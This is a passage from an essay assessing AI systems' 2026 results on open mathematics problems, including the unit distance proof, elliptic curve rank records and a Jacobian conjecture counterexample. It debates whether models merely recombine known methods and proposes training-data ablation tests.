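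Many of the ideas in the proof were old. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and others had used such sequences to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The method for finding many numbers of length 1 resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Even the idea of looking for counterexamples in such systems was not entirely new. According to Alon and colleagues, the new parts were letting the system grow without limit in this problem and the two lemmas that make this work. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so the model also had to pursue a possibility that they thought unlikely. Its proof was more complicated than necessary, and Will Sawin later found that a single prime number could replace the many it had used.

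### Counting the solved problems

There have been many more results, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that 95 of the top 300 were resolved in 2026, 88 of them with AI involvement. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI has not succeeded mainly by finding exceptions.

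The number of mentions measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't the same as how hard it is. A model has a large literature to draw on for a much-discussed problem, but many people have usually tried and failed to solve it.

The count also leaves out the failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release of 372 results, which came from about 4,000 problems given to the model. The success rate was therefore about 9%, or lower without partial solutions. That is extraordinary for unsolved problems, but the model still failed on most of them.

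AI has had a more limited kind of success with elliptic curves. One such curve, y² = x³ − 2, has the rational solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at this point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational solution, and repeating the step gives more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The new curves are real discoveries, but they came from using a known method more effectively. Whether ranks have an upper limit is still unknown.

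### The model and the rest of the system

Only the Othello experiment compares the same network with and without pretraining. The ARC and mathematics results come from whole systems, which may combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, external memory, tools and human direction. Pretraining is the most likely source of a model's knowledge of number theory, but the unit distance proof can't show whether pretraining alone would have enabled the model to use that knowledge. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problem with the same amount of computation.

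Search explains some results better than others. According to Leech and colleagues, the October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, so they did not depend on thousands of agents working together. The human contribution also varies. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It did not count one solution because the human authors could not separate their own reasoning from the model's.

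### Is it all recombination?

A sceptic can accept all these proofs and still argue that the models only recombine known methods. The models have been trained on far more mathematics than any person has read and can try combinations without tiring, so they find connections that specialists in separate fields have missed. The unit distance proof fits this description well. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI largely agrees, and in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem* he describes such models as good at "combining existing things". On this view, the models are excellent at using the ideas in their training data but may be unable to go beyond them.

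Human mathematicians recombine ideas too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, which addressed very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Applying a method where nobody had thought to use it is generalisation beyond stored answers. Sceptics therefore have to make the narrower claim that models succeed only when every important ingredient is already in the literature.

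The Jacobian counterexample is a harder case for this view. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's Claude Fable produced a map in three variables that satisfies the condition but sends three different points to the same place. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) gives a formula by which 1,329 coefficients had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians have since explained it through the multiplication of a linear and a quadratic polynomial, which is elementary. But this later explanation doesn't show how the model found the map, and almost any proof looks like a combination of familiar parts once someone has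 understood it.

For better evidence, experts could rate how far each open problem is from known methods before a model attempts it. If the success rate fell to zero for the most distant problems, that would support the sceptic. OpenAI's roughly 3,600 failures would be very useful for this test, but the company published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results.

A more direct test would copy the experiments in which researchers removed drawings from CLIP's training data. A developer could pretrain a model without any mathematics that mentions or depends on Golod and Shafarevich's construction, then give it the unit distance problem. If the model reinvented the construction, recombining published methods would no longer be enough to explain the proof. If it failed, but an otherwise identical model trained with the removed papers succeeded, the proof would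 have depended on the model having seen the construction in training.
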